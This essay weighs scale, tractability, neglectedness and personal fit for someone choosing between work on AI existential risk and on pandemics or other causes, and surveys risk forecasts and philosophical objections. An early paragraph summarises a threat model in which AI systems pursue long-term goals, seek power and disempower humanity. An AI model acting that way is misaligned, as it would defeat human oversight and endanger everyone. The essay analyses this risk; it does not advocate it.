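# Personal fit, tractability and the scale of AI existential risk in choosing a career

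## How the choice is framed: scale, tractability, neglectedness and personal fit

An epidemiologist who wants to do as much good as she can with her career might stay in pandemic prevention, the field she trained for, or retrain to work on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Effective altruism is a movement of people who use evidence and argument to look for the most valuable ways of helping others, and try to direct money and careers towards them. Many of them would say that AI is the larger and more neglected problem. Others would reply that she would be far better at stopping pandemics than at anything to do with AI. Both claims can be true, so she needs a way to weigh one against the other.

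Existential risk from AI is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. *Loss of control*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argues that companies will probably build AI systems that pursue long-term goals, and that such systems may seek power because power helps with almost any goal. In its account, these systems could succeed in permanently disempowering humanity, and people may still build them without adequate safeguards because they misjudge the danger or fear losing a race. 80,000 Hours considers this argument strong but not decisive. It also reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, said in May 2026 that no major AI company had reported clear evidence of its systems seeking long-term power.

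Proponents call the risk large because they think it is fairly likely and because the loss would affect all future generations as well as everyone alive. The second reason carries the most weight with longtermists, who believe that effects on the long-run future matter greatly, or most, in deciding what to do. *Longtermists should work on AI*, a post on the movement's online forum, argues that longtermists who want to have an impact should strongly consider working on AI directly, or on things that improve how it develops. Proponents call the risk neglected because few people work on it. 80,000 Hours estimates that a few thousand do, roughly the number employed by one environmental organisation, the Nature Conservancy.

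### The three-factor formula

Holden Karnofsky developed the usual framework for comparing problems around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, a grant-making project that later became Open Philanthropy and is now Coefficient Giving. According to the EA Forum's *ITN framework*, Owen Cotton-Barratt, an Oxford researcher, gave it a quantitative form in late 2014, and 80,000 Hours then popularised that version among people choosing careers. It has three factors, each with its own units:

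- scale = good done ÷ share of the problem solved
- tractability = share of the problem solved ÷ proportional increase in resources
- neglectedness = proportional increase in resources ÷ one extra worker (or dollar)

Multiplying scale, tractability and neglectedness gives the good done per extra worker, which is the marginal value of working on the problem given what others are already doing. The other terms cancel because "share of the problem solved" is the denominator of scale and the numerator of tractability, while "proportional increase in resources" is the denominator of tractability and the numerator of neglectedness.

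Scale is the easiest factor to grasp. Curing a disease with a million sufferers does a hundred times as much good as curing an equally bad disease with ten thousand. Tractability, which 80,000 Hours calls "solvability", is conventionally measured as the share of the problem that doubling resources would solve. 80,000 Hours replaced a qualitative score with this definition in February 2017, and suggested that a doubling might remove 10–100% of the damage where progress is easy and only 1% where it is slow.

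Neglectedness measures how much one more person adds to a field in proportion to its size. One recruit adds 0.1% to a workforce of 1,000 and 0.01% to a workforce of 10,000. This matters because of diminishing returns, which are usually assumed to be logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of resources solves about the same further share, t, of the problem. Going from R workers to R + 1 then solves t × log₂((R + 1)/R) of the problem, which is close to 1.44 × t/R for any sizeable R. A newcomer to a field with ten times the workers therefore contributes about a tenth as much. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* makes the same point with money. Doubling a $1 billion field costs $1 billion and doubling a $10 billion field costs $10 billion, but both buy the same proportional progress.

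80,000 Hours thinks it most plausible that returns follow a logarithmic curve, though it says they can increase when fewer than about 100 people work on an issue. Will MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder have since proposed a variant of the framework that replaces neglectedness with "leverage" and also covers constant or increasing returns.

*Against neglectedness*, another forum post, objects that the formula's middle terms are irrelevant once the units cancel, so the equation is only good done per extra person "in fancy clothing". The algebra is correct. Splitting the equation into three parts is useful only if people can estimate the parts better than the whole, which is how 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* defends it. *Against neglectedness* also points out that tractability is undefined where nobody works yet, because any percentage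 increase from zero is infinite. This is a flaw in the formula, but it does not affect the epidemiologist, who is choosing between two fields that already have workers.

### Personal fit and the break-even ratio

So far the formula describes a typical extra worker. To describe this particular one, it needs a fourth multiplier. 80,000 Hours' *Personal fit* defines fit as a ratio: the productivity a person would have in a job over the long term, divided by the average productivity of the other people likely to take it. A fit of 3 means that she gets through as much as three typical recruits. Since fit is a pure number, the product keeps its units:

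good done by this person = scale × tractability × neglectedness × personal fit

Now set the two options equal. The epidemiologist does the same good in either field when the four-factor product for AI equals the four-factor product for pandemics. Move the two fits to one side and everything else to the other, and her fit for pandemics divided by her fit for AI must equal

break-even ratio = (scale × tractability × neglectedness of the larger problem) ÷ (scale × tractability × neglectedness of the smaller problem)

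She should stay where she is if her fit ratio exceeds this number and move if it falls short. The following figures are invented round numbers, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | AI risk | Pandemics |
|---|---|---|
| Good done by solving the whole problem | 1,000 units | 50 units |
| Share solved by doubling the workforce | 5% | 10% |
| Present workforce | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Good done by one more typical worker | 0.05 units | 0.0025 units |

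The last row spreads the gain from a doubling evenly over the new workers. A logarithmic curve would raise both entries by the same factor of 1.44, so their ratio would not change. That ratio is 20 because AI is 20 times larger, half as tractable and twice as neglected. Suppose the epidemiologist would do the work of three typical recruits in pandemic prevention and three-tenths of one in AI. Her fit ratio is 10, below the break-even ratio of 20, so she would do more good in AI, at 0.015 units a year against 0.0075 in pandemics. But if doubling the AI workforce solved only 1% of that problem instead of 5%, the break-even ratio would fall to 4, and she should stay in pandemic prevention.

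When comparing two options, only the ratio of each multiplier matters. Someone who would be ten times as productive as the typical recruit in both fields has very high personal fit, but that doesn't help them choose which to enter. Similarly, if solving either problem would protect trillions of future lives, that shared scale cancels out of the comparison.

The definition of fit can also mislead, because it compares a person with the others who would take the job, and those people differ between fields. An epidemiologist with some statistics might look weak beside applicants with doctorates in machine learning but strong, with the same abilities, beside applicants for a public health post. The fit ratio is therefore meaningful only when used with marginal values for those same typical recruits. The EA Forum's *Personal fit* adds that fit measures absolute advantage, and that comparative advantage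 becomes the relevant measure when people can coordinate who does what.

### The 80,000 Hours scoring table

80,000 Hours also turned the formula into a scoring sheet, most of which dates from 2017. Each two-point increase represents a tenfold increase, so users add scores instead of multiplying.

| Factor | Scores | Lowest score | Highest score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | 0–16 | Solving it saves 100 years of healthy life a year | Solving it cuts extinction risk by 10% | Eight orders of magnitude |
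| Neglectedness | 0–12 | $100 billion a year, or a million staff | $100,000 a year or less, or one person | Six |
| Tractability | 0–8 | Doubling effort solves 0.01% | Doubling effort solves all of it | Four |
| Personal fit | 0–4 | No relevant skills, or no motivation | Could be a world leader in the field | Two |

The last column shows the limits that 80,000 Hours chose for its sheet, so it does not establish that scale matters most and fit least. Two real problems may score similarly even on a factor with a wide range. The ranges are also narrower in practice than they look. Unless it has searched thoroughly, 80,000 Hours assumes that somebody is already spending at least $1 million on any given problem, which rules out the highest neglectedness scores. Its scores also imply that some problems are 10,000 times more effective to work on than others, but it believes the real differences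 are smaller, because a very high score may be a mistake and work on unpromising problems sometimes turns out to be unexpectedly useful.

The scores also depend on how broadly a user defines a problem. 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* cites an estimate of about $130 billion a year for preventing and mitigating disease outbreaks worldwide. In its current list of problems, 80,000 Hours puts spending on preventing engineered pandemics at $1–2 billion. The change in definition alone makes a difference of roughly a hundredfold, or four points. Either figure is usable if scale is assessed for the same problem. Combining the harm from all pandemics with the budget for engineered ones would make the field look about a hundred times better than it is.

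80,000 Hours has reasonable confidence in a ranking when two problems differ by four points or more, and calls a difference of three or fewer a close call. The invented example above, with its ratio of 20, comes to 2.6 points, so it is a close call. Four points is also the full width of the fit scale, so a person would have to be hopeless in one field and a potential world leader in the other to cancel a gap that 80,000 Hours regards as clear. But the bottom of the fit scale looks too generous. 80,000 Hours warns in the same framework that someone who finds a field totally demotivating will have almost no impact in it. That could be much less than a hundredth of what a world leader achieves, so a bad enough fit can overturn any ranking.

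### Three choices that are easy to confuse

How much of the formula remains in dispute depends on what a person is choosing between. Take somebody already committed to AI risk who is deciding between technical research and policy. Both jobs address the same problem, so its scale is on both sides and cancels. The decision turns on how much a typical person achieves in each job and on how well this person would do it. Proving to her that AI is the most important problem in the world would not help her choose. (She could treat research and policy as separate sub-problems, each with its own tractability and neglectedness, but the size of the overall risk would still cancel.)

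The epidemiologist is choosing between AI and another existential risk. Extinction from a virus and extinction from AI would forfeit roughly the same future, so the comparison of scale comes down mainly to the two probabilities. In *Ajeya's quick takes* in October 2025, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, put existential risk at about 20–30% from AI and 1–3% from biology. She still suggested that many generalists working on AI, people good at operations, writing or analysis, should probably switch to biosecurity, because it is more neglected and has plenty of straightforward work waiting. On those figures, scale favours AI by somewhere between 7 and 30 times, so neglectedness, tractability and fit together would have to favour biosecurity by at least as much to justify switching. Cotra put no numbers on these three factors, and said that biosecurity was not her field and that she was partly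 deferring to others on the size of the risk.

One commenter objected that comparing probabilities of catastrophe leaves out the value of making a future with AI go well, beyond surviving it. If that value counts, the two sides balance less evenly. Cotra replied that people who are persuaded by this and suited to working on it have a stronger reason than most to choose AI, but that most generalists in the field work on AI takeover and misuse, where the comparison with biology is fair. 80,000 Hours' *Pandemic prevention and biosecurity* ranks biological risk below AI, mainly because it is less likely to be existential, but counts it among the most tractable problems on its list and possibly the best option for someone with a background in biology.

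A choice between AI and global health, or between AI and animal welfare, is much harder to put numbers on. Almost nothing cancels when a change in the probability of extinction is divided by years of healthy life or animals spared from factory farms. The scoring sheet includes exchange rates between these units, but 80,000 Hours describes them as extremely uncertain and very sensitive to moral judgements. Different judgements can change the order of the causes as well as the size of the gap. 80,000 Hours says that for someone who rejected its views on transformative AI, existential risk, future generations and uncertain bets, AI would stand out less, and factory farming and global health would rank higher. If that person also gave no moral weight to animals, global health might come first. The break-even ratio would then be below one, and a doctor would not need to be a better fit for malaria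 work to prefer it.

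## Estimates of how much larger AI risk is than other problems

Most comparisons of AI with other existential risks start from *The Precipice* (2020), by the philosopher Toby Ord. His best guesses for the chance of existential catastrophe in the following hundred years were 1 in 10 from AI whose goals conflict with ours, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 from each of nuclear war and climate change. On those figures, AI is about three times as large a risk as engineered pandemics and 100 times as large a risk as nuclear war.

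Ord gave no new numbers in *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, because he had rounded most of the old ones to the nearest factor of ten and thought that none had moved that far. He said that climate risk was down, nuclear risk was up, and the picture for pandemics and AI was mixed. One of his reasons for worrying about nuclear war was that the MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, had pulled out. This also makes the field more neglected. If returns are logarithmic, losing 45% of a field's resources makes each remaining dollar or worker about 1.8 times as valuable, even if the risk stays the same.

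Ord also warned readers that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low, a caveat that *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* finds surprisingly confident for such a topic. Even errors of that size matter a great deal when one estimate is divided by another. If the AI figure is three times too high and the pandemic figure three times too low, pandemics are the larger risk by a factor of three. If the errors run the other way, the risk from AI is 27 times the risk from pandemics.

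### The forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a tournament on existential risk from June to October 2022 with 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over a year or two. Participants made their own forecasts, then debated them in teams and revised them. Because no one could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction, FRI rewarded persuasive reasoning and accurate guesses about what other participants would say. "Extinction" meant a human population below 5,000, and "catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

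Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), reports the superforecasters' median estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 as 0.38% from AI, 0.074% from nuclear war and 0.01% from engineered pathogens. The AI experts' median for AI was 3%. According to a reader's comment on FRI's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the nuclear experts' median for nuclear war was 0.55%. The table shows these estimates as ratios, alongside Ord's ratios and those implied by Ajeya Cotra's estimates of 20–30% for AI and 1–3% for biology.

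| Estimate | AI ÷ engineered pandemics | AI ÷ nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, existential catastrophe | 3 | 100 |
| Cotra, with Ord's figure for nuclear war | 7–30 | 200–300 |
| Superforecasters, extinction | 38 | 5 |
| Experts, each on their own subject, extinction | – | 5.5 |
| Superforecasters, catastrophe | 2.7 | 0.5 |

Dividing one person's high estimate for AI risk by another person's low estimate for nuclear war is a bad way to compare the two. A 30% risk from AI is 300 times Ord's 0.1% for nuclear war, but FRI found that participants who gave higher figures for AI also tended to give higher figures for nuclear weapons and biology. Someone who believes in a 30% risk from AI therefore probably doesn't share Ord's estimate for nuclear war, and their own ratio is likely to be lower than 300.

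Much of the remaining disagreement comes from the definitions. Ord counted all existential catastrophes, including unrecoverable collapse and permanent dystopia, while FRI counted only near-total death. A virus could plausibly wreck civilisation for good without reaching every remote island, so a strict definition makes estimates of pandemic risk much lower. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, suggests that participants may have rated AI highest for extinction because an AI could deliberately hunt down survivors. An epidemiologist who accepts the superforecasters' numbers but cares about irreversible collapse as much as extinction should therefore use a ratio well below 38.

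The superforecasters put the chance of catastrophe at 4% from nuclear war and 2.13% from AI, so by their estimates nuclear war is the bigger threat to people alive now. The AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 12%. Yet when FRI asked how to divide the time of 100 new researchers among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. Hadshar tentatively suggests that they saw AI as underfunded at the margin. If so, the superforecasters did what the formula recommends and let neglectedness outweigh AI's roughly twofold disadvantage in scale.

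### How far to trust the forecasts

The experts' 3% is about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion, with incentives to share the best arguments, did not materially change either group's forecasts. Their accuracy so far doesn't show which group's estimate is more reliable either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 of the short-range questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and finds that experts and superforecasters performed about equally well overall.

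Both groups have weaknesses. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, against 9% of the superforecasters, so the experts were more likely to have absorbed the movement's views on AI beforehand. The superforecasters may have known too little about AI. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part and was more worried about AI than most, recalls that many of his fellow superforecasters suspected recent progress was hype, and that he met nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. The tournament also ended just before ChatGPT came out. Alexander notes that the estimated risk of an AI catastrophe on the forecasting site Metaculus rose from 6% in summer 2022 to 15% a year later. However, most of the tournament participants whom FRI contacted again in May 2023 had not changed their minds. Alexander had put the risk of extinction from AI at 33%, and lowered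 this to 20–25% out of respect for the tournament's results.

The superforecasters' answers depended on how capable they expected AI to become. Among those who completed a follow-up survey, the median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.225%. It rose to 1% if they assumed that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can cheaply replace human labour, arrives by 2070. Many forecasters now expect it much sooner, so 1% is probably the better guide to what these people's views imply today. If their estimate for nuclear war stays the same, the risk of extinction from AI is about 14 times as large.

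How FRI phrased the question may matter even more. In a related survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk were lower by a factor of a million when people answered in odds ("1 in so many") than when they answered in percentages. An FRI employee replied in the comments that the phrasing probably affected the tournament's participants less, since the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to thinking in probabilities. That seems right, but an effect a thousandth as large would still change estimates by a factor of 1,000, and nobody had tested the effect of phrasing on experts.

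The newest figures come from Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which describes a May–June 2026 survey of a panel of AI experts whom the institute surveys repeatedly. The median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. "Catastrophe" again means the death of more than 10% of humanity, so these figures aren't comparable to Ord's. The survey also asked about catastrophes from any cause. In the rapid scenario, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI, which makes AI risk twice as large as all other risks combined. In the slow scenario, the share was about 30%, which makes it less than half as large as the others combined. Some respondents thought AI was so entangled with war and disease that separating them made little sense, which would mean that people who work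 on pandemics are already working on part of the AI problem.

A statistical objection applies to all of these lists. *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, a forum post from June 2026, argues that ranking uncertain guesses inflates whichever comes top, because overestimated threats tend to rank above underestimated ones. It simulates a researcher who ranks 100 threats using guesses that are typically within a factor of 100 of the truth, and finds a median overestimate of the top threat of about 60,000-fold. The author calls this figure highly uncertain, and it depends heavily on the assumed true probabilities, most of which are within a few multiples of one in ten million. If threats are that rare, any estimate near 10% is almost certainly wrong. People who worry about AI would say that they did not pick it at random from 100 threats, but have particular reasons to expect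 danger from machines more capable than humans. Still, the bias is worst where estimates vary most, so correcting for it should lower the estimate for AI by more than the estimate for nuclear war.

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* goes further and argues that governments should not use such forecasts at all. But a person choosing a career can't avoid judging the relative size of the risks, because whatever she chooses, she acts as if the ratio were above or below some number. For AI compared with pandemics, the estimates above support ratios from about 3 to 40.

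### What effective altruism's leaders thought

Ratios of probabilities can't be used to compare AI with malaria. To make that kind of comparison, 80,000 Hours surveyed the people who run effective altruist organisations, mostly at a gathering in Oakland, California, in August 2017 and again in June 2018. The samples were small, with 38 people the first time and 37 the second, from organisations such as Open Philanthropy, GiveWell and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In 2018 each respondent imagined a $1,000 donation to a fund for building the effective altruism community, then estimated how much money would do equal good in each of three other funds, for the long-term future, animal welfare and global health.

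80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) reports median answers that made a donation to the long-term fund 20 times as valuable as one to the global health fund. The 2018 figure differs between versions. The text of 80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018) rates the long-term fund 1.6 times as cost-effective as the community fund, and the community fund 20 times as cost-effective as the global health fund, which implies a ratio of 32. The table in the same article gives the long-term and global health funds scores of 167 and 5, a ratio of 33. A shorter announcement rounded 1.6 up to 2, which would give 40. The three 2018 figures describe the same result, and each is a ratio between two medians, so possibly no respondent held that view.

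Unlike the estimates of risk, these answers already include tractability and neglectedness, because they compare what one more donation would achieve. They therefore estimate the break-even ratio directly, at least for donors. They may also apply to careers. When 80,000 Hours asked whether the answers were a good proxy for the value of people going to work in each area, three-quarters of respondents gave a 3 or a 4 on a scale from 0 to 4. Taken at face value, the 2018 result means that a doctor would have to be 33 times as productive in global health, relative to typical recruits in each field, to justify staying in global health. On 80,000 Hours' scoring sheet, a ratio of 33 is worth about three points, which is on the border of a close call.

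The answers varied enormously around the medians. In 2017 the answers at the 10th and 90th percentiles differed by a factor of 3,000, though some people had mistakenly given 1/x instead of x on one of the trickiest questions. In 2018 the scores for the global health fund ran from 1 at the 10th percentile to 63 at the 90th, and those for the long-term fund from 16 to 283.

The estimates also depended on who answered. 80,000 Hours had invited few people from charities that work directly on poverty or animals, so in 2018 it approached 20 effective altruists who did such work, and 13 replied. Based on their median answers, the long-term fund was only three times as cost-effective as the global health fund. When those of the 13 who had rated all four funds were added to the original sample, the overall ratio fell to 10. In a 2017 survey of 1,450 members of the wider community, 41% considered poverty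 the top priority.

As possible explanations, 80,000 Hours suggests that leaders may have heard better arguments for longtermism than ordinary members have, or that organisations may hire and promote people who already agree with them. Many leaders began with global poverty or animal welfare and later changed their minds, which counts in their favour. But the survey can't separate the effect of good arguments from that of social pressure, and the long-term fund wasn't only for AI. I therefore read 20 and 33 only as measures of informed opinion at that time.

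### Lives saved, with and without future generations

The alternative to asking people is to calculate. Suppose that $10 billion of work on AI would lower the chance of human extinction by 0.01 percentage points, or 1 in 10,000, a figure invented for easy arithmetic. At that rate, $100 million would lower it by one in a million. Since about 8 billion people are alive, that would save 8,000 lives in expectation, at $12,500 each. By comparison, the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2021 that handing out bed nets against malaria saved a life for roughly $5,000. The figure for AI depends on how many people count, and this calculation counts only those alive today.

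| People counted | Expected lives saved by a one-in-a-million reduction | Cost per life | Value per dollar relative to bed nets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion alive today | 8,000 | $12,500 | 0.4 |
| 8 billion a century for a million years | 80 million | $1.25 | 4,000 |
| 10⁴⁰ future people | 10³⁴ | 10⁻²⁶ dollars | 5 × 10²⁹ |

Some longtermists regard 10⁴⁰ as a cautious number, because they expect humanity's descendants to settle other star systems.

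The result in the first row depends on how much risk the money removes. If $10 billion reduced the risk by 0.1 percentage points instead of 0.01, AI spending would be four times as cost-effective as bed nets, even without counting future people. If it reduced the risk by 0.001 points, bed nets would be 25 times as cost-effective. Nobody can estimate the reduction to within a factor of ten, so a person who cares only about the present generation could reasonably choose either.

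The astronomical ratios come entirely from multiplying by the number of future people. That step assumes that humanity, if it survives this danger, will last for a very long time, and that bed nets have no effect on the long-run future.

### Whether survival now secures the future

David Thorstad, a philosopher, attacks the assumption of long survival. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, extends a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. In its simplest version, every century that humanity survives is worth the same amount, v, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, r. Surviving the present century is then worth v + (1 − r)v + (1 − r)²v + …, which adds up to v/r. Work that cuts this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of surviving it by f × r. Multiplying the two gives the value of the work:

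f × r × v/r = f × v

If every century is equally valuable, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth a tenth of a century, whether the risk is 20% or 0.2%, and removing all of it is worth one century. A higher risk gives the work more to remove, but it also shortens the future that the work protects, and the two effects cancel out. If later centuries are better than earlier ones, a higher risk makes the work less valuable. When the value of each century grows linearly (v, 2v, 3v and so on), removing a fraction f of this century's risk is worth f × v/r, where r is the risk per century. Someone who thinks the risk is 100 times greater should therefore value the same proportional reduction 100 times less.

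If the simple model applies Ord's total risk of 1 in 6 to every century, humanity can expect about six more centuries, including this one. At 8 billion people a century, a one-in-a-million reduction in risk saves 48,000 lives, at roughly $2,100 each. That makes AI work 2.4 times as cost-effective as bed nets, a gap that an ordinary difference in personal fit could close.

The usual reply is that the risk won't stay the same. On the "time of perils" view, humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period, and the risk will fall sharply if it survives. Ord hopes for "existential security", a state in which institutions keep the risk low. If the risk fell to 1 in 10,000 a century, humanity could expect to last about 10,000 centuries, which again gives the ratio of 4,000 in the second row of the table. One commenter on the forum version of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*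 thought even that rate absurdly high over the long run, since it leaves practically no chance of surviving for ten billion years.

The tournament provides a little evidence about whether people expect such a fall. Assuming artificial general intelligence by 2070, the median expert gave a 6% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and 7% by 2200, which puts nearly all the risk before 2100. The superforecasters said 1% and 3%, which puts most of it after 2100. Even a constant risk of 1% a century would leave humanity about 100 centuries on average, far short of 10,000.

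But the reply holds even if the fall in risk is far from certain. Someone who sees only a 1% chance of risk falling to 1 in 10,000 per century should still expect 100 centuries from that possibility alone, which makes AI 40 times as good as bed nets on the invented costs. Thorstad's argument therefore shows that a high estimate of present risk isn't enough to produce a large ratio, but the ratio is still large for anyone who takes the time of perils seriously.

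### Whether anyone can predict effects that last

Christian Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* starts from a different worry, that long-run effects are too hard to predict to guide action. It models this as a constant chance that a later event wipes out the difference an action made. Humanity might avoid extinction this century and die out in the next, or it might have recovered anyway. Such an event becomes more likely to have happened as time passes, so the action's expected benefit fades.

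How quickly the expected benefit of reducing existential risk fades depends on how often events that would cancel it occur and how fast civilisation grows. If humanity spreads through space, reducing existential risk does more expected good than ordinary charity in Tarsney's model as long as the chance of a cancelling event stays below roughly 1.3% a century. If each new planet takes 1,000 years to settle before people move on, the threshold drops to about 0.15%. Ord's estimate of existential risk this century is more than ten times the higher threshold, so the case for prioritising existential risk again depends on the risk falling in later centuries.

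Tarsney finds that longtermism holds up for people who simply maximise expected value, because even a small chance of a vast and stable civilisation is worth a great deal. On some plausible views of the world, though, this result depends on tiny chances of enormous benefits. A person who wouldn't give up a sure benefit for a one-in-a-billion chance of an astronomical one has reason not to rely on the lower rows of the table, even if every number in them is right.

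### Whether ordinary causes also affect the future

Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering, questions the assumption that bed nets affect only the present. In *Why Charities Usually Don't Differ Astronomically in Expected Cost-Effectiveness*, he argues that almost any charity has side effects on the problems other charities work on. Children saved from malaria grow up to work, vote and have families, and a few become scientists or officials. Each of these changes humanity's long-run prospects only slightly, but if the future is astronomically large, even a slight change to it has an astronomically large effect.

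Suppose a dollar spent on bed nets does a thousandth as much for humanity's long-run survival as a dollar spent on reducing AI risk. With a million years of future people, counting this effect lowers the ratio of the AI dollar's value to the bed net dollar's from 4,000 to 800. With 10⁴⁰ future people, the ratio falls from 5 × 10²⁹ to 1,000, and it stays there however many more people the future contains, because each extra person adds to the value of both.

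*How much does work in AI safety help the world?* reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Fewer than 10 billion people are alive, and together they may have a lot of influence over the future, so an equal share of that influence is about one in 10 billion. The post suggests comparing the effect of a career in AI safety with that share instead of multiplying the effect by all future lives. At the invented price used above, a career costing $4 million in salary and overheads would cut extinction risk by 4 in 100 million. That is 400 times an equal share, which is far less than 10²⁹ but still a strong argument for the career.

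Longtermists can answer that nobody knows whether bed nets help or harm the long-run future. Saving lives might bring more people to work on humanity's problems, or it might speed up economic growth and, with it, dangerous technology. If these possibilities balance exactly, the expected long-run effect of bed nets is zero and the ratio is astronomical again. But for the ratio to reach 10²⁹, the good and bad effects would have to cancel almost perfectly, which is a strong assumption. The effects of AI work would also have to be free of this doubt, and they aren't, since safety research can make AI systems more useful and so speed up their development. A thousandfold advantage for AI is still possible and would be more than enough to decide most career choices, but supporting it requires evidence that work on AI changes the future more than other work does.

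## The argument that tractability varies less than scale, and its limits

The size of a problem doesn't tell us how much of it people can solve. The usual reply to arguments from the scale of AI risk is therefore that a smaller problem may be so much easier to solve that it is the better one to work on. In a May 2022 post titled *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, the AI safety researcher Thomas Kwa argued that people who give this reply are claiming more than they realise.

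Kwa starts with an imagined conversation in which Amy thinks cause A is 300 times larger in scale than cause B. Bernard agrees, but replies that A might be 100 times less tractable, and concludes that B should get a third as many resources as A. (The 300 is the ratio of a 30% risk from AI to Ord's figure for nuclear war.) Bernard's conclusion follows from his premises if returns are logarithmic. The last worker in each cause then does equal good when the two workforces are proportional to scale × tractability, which is 300 × 1 for A and 1 × 100 for B, or three to one. But Kwa disputes that anyone should expect to find a hundredfold difference in tractability.

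### From logarithmic returns to a range of 100

As a baseline, Kwa takes a problem that one doubling of resources has a 10% chance of solving. If the problem can be solved gradually, the doubling instead gets 10% of the way to a solution. If a problem were ten times less tractable, each doubling would achieve only 1%, and reaching 10% would take ten doublings, or about 1,000 (2¹⁰) times the resources. Kwa thinks humanity would do better than that on most things that are possible in principle. With 1,000 times the effort, he would expect much more than a 10% chance of starting a colony on Mars or proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was still unproven when he wrote.

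In the other direction, if a problem were ten times more tractable than the baseline, doubling the resources spent on it would solve nearly all of it. Problems that easy are rarely also large and neglected. A doubling should therefore solve between 1% and 100% of most problems worth comparing, a 100-fold range, whereas 80,000 Hours' scoring sheet allows a 10,000-fold range. Kwa concedes that the range in practice might be closer to 1,000-fold.

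| Share solved by one doubling | Doublings to solve 10% | Resources to solve 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1 | 1.07 times the present level |
| 10% | 1 | 2 times |
| 1% | 10 | About 1,000 times |
| 0.1% | 100 | About 10³⁰ times |

For Bernard to be right, doubling the effort on each problem would have to solve all of B but only 1% of A, or 10% of B but only 0.1% of A. In the first case B would be extremely easy, and in the second no imaginable increase in effort would make much difference to A.

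One commenter asked whether Kwa was assuming his conclusion. Kwa answered that he assumes each individual problem's tractability stays much the same as its field grows, and derives from this a claim about how much tractability differs between problems. That is a fair defence, but the derivation needs a second premise, because a curve that solves 0.001% of a problem per doubling of effort is just as logarithmic as one that solves 10%. Kwa excludes the flatter curve by judging that a thousandfold increase in effort would nearly always produce noticeable progress. This is easier to believe of a Mars colony, which needs more of what people already know how to build, than of a problem that nobody knows how to start on.

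### Why ignorance of difficulty produces logarithmic returns

The reason for expecting logarithmic returns comes from *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), in which Cotton-Barratt considers problems that people need to solve only once, such as building an economical fusion reactor or writing down a precise description of human values. He supposes that each has a fixed difficulty, and that effort achieves nothing until it reaches that level, at which point it solves the whole problem. But nobody knows the level, even to the nearest factor of ten.

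Someone that ignorant can spread their belief evenly across the orders of magnitude between x, the least effort that might be enough, and y, the most that might be necessary. The chance that a total effort of z solves the problem is then

ln(z/x) ÷ ln(y/x)

and every doubling of z adds the same amount, ln 2 ÷ ln(y/x). Suppose that a problem might take anything from 1,000 to 1 million worker-years. Then each doubling adds 0.69 ÷ 6.91, which is 10%. Kwa's baseline is what a person gets by being unsure of a problem's difficulty by a factor of 1,000.

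Her uncertainty about how much effort the problem needs would have to span a factor of 10³⁰ to bring the figure down to 1% by itself, and nobody is that unsure about a problem they believe people can solve. Doubt about whether any amount of effort would work lowers the figure much more easily. If there is only one chance in ten that the problem has a solution, each doubling adds 1% instead of 10%, and if there is one chance in 100, it adds 0.1%. A defender of Bernard's position should therefore argue that A may be impossible, because arguing that it is very hard would lower the figure only slightly.

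Another commenter objected that effort already spent without success is evidence that a problem is intractable. That is true, but past failure may not weaken the case for the next doubling of effort. Suppose there was initially an even chance that a solution exists, somewhere between 1,000 and 1 million worker-years away. After 100,000 worker-years of failure, the chance that a solution exists has fallen from 50% to 25%. Yet the next doubling now has a 7.5% chance of finding it, up from 5%, because the easy possibilities have been ruled out and the remaining ones span fewer doublings. The objection succeeds if people had good reason to expect an early solution, because most of the chance of success then lay in the work already done.

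The model also implies that one person rarely determines whether a problem gets solved. If people are sure that a problem has a solution within the same limits, and it has already absorbed 10,000 worker-years, Cotton-Barratt's formula for the next unit of effort gives a 40-year career about a 1 in 1,150 chance of being what solves it. Those odds may still make the career very worthwhile if the problem is an existential risk, but they are much lower than people may expect from a determined effort.

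Whole fields seem to behave similarly. In a companion essay, Cotton-Barratt imagines a field with many problems whose difficulty varies by several orders of magnitude and is unrelated to their benefit. There are about as many problems that take 10 to 100 units of effort as problems that take 1 to 10, but solving the harder group takes ten times the work. If researchers start with the easiest problems, each tenfold increase in total effort therefore adds roughly the same benefit. He found a similar pattern when researchers pick the problems with the most benefit per unit of effort, and one close to it when they spread their effort evenly over all the problems.

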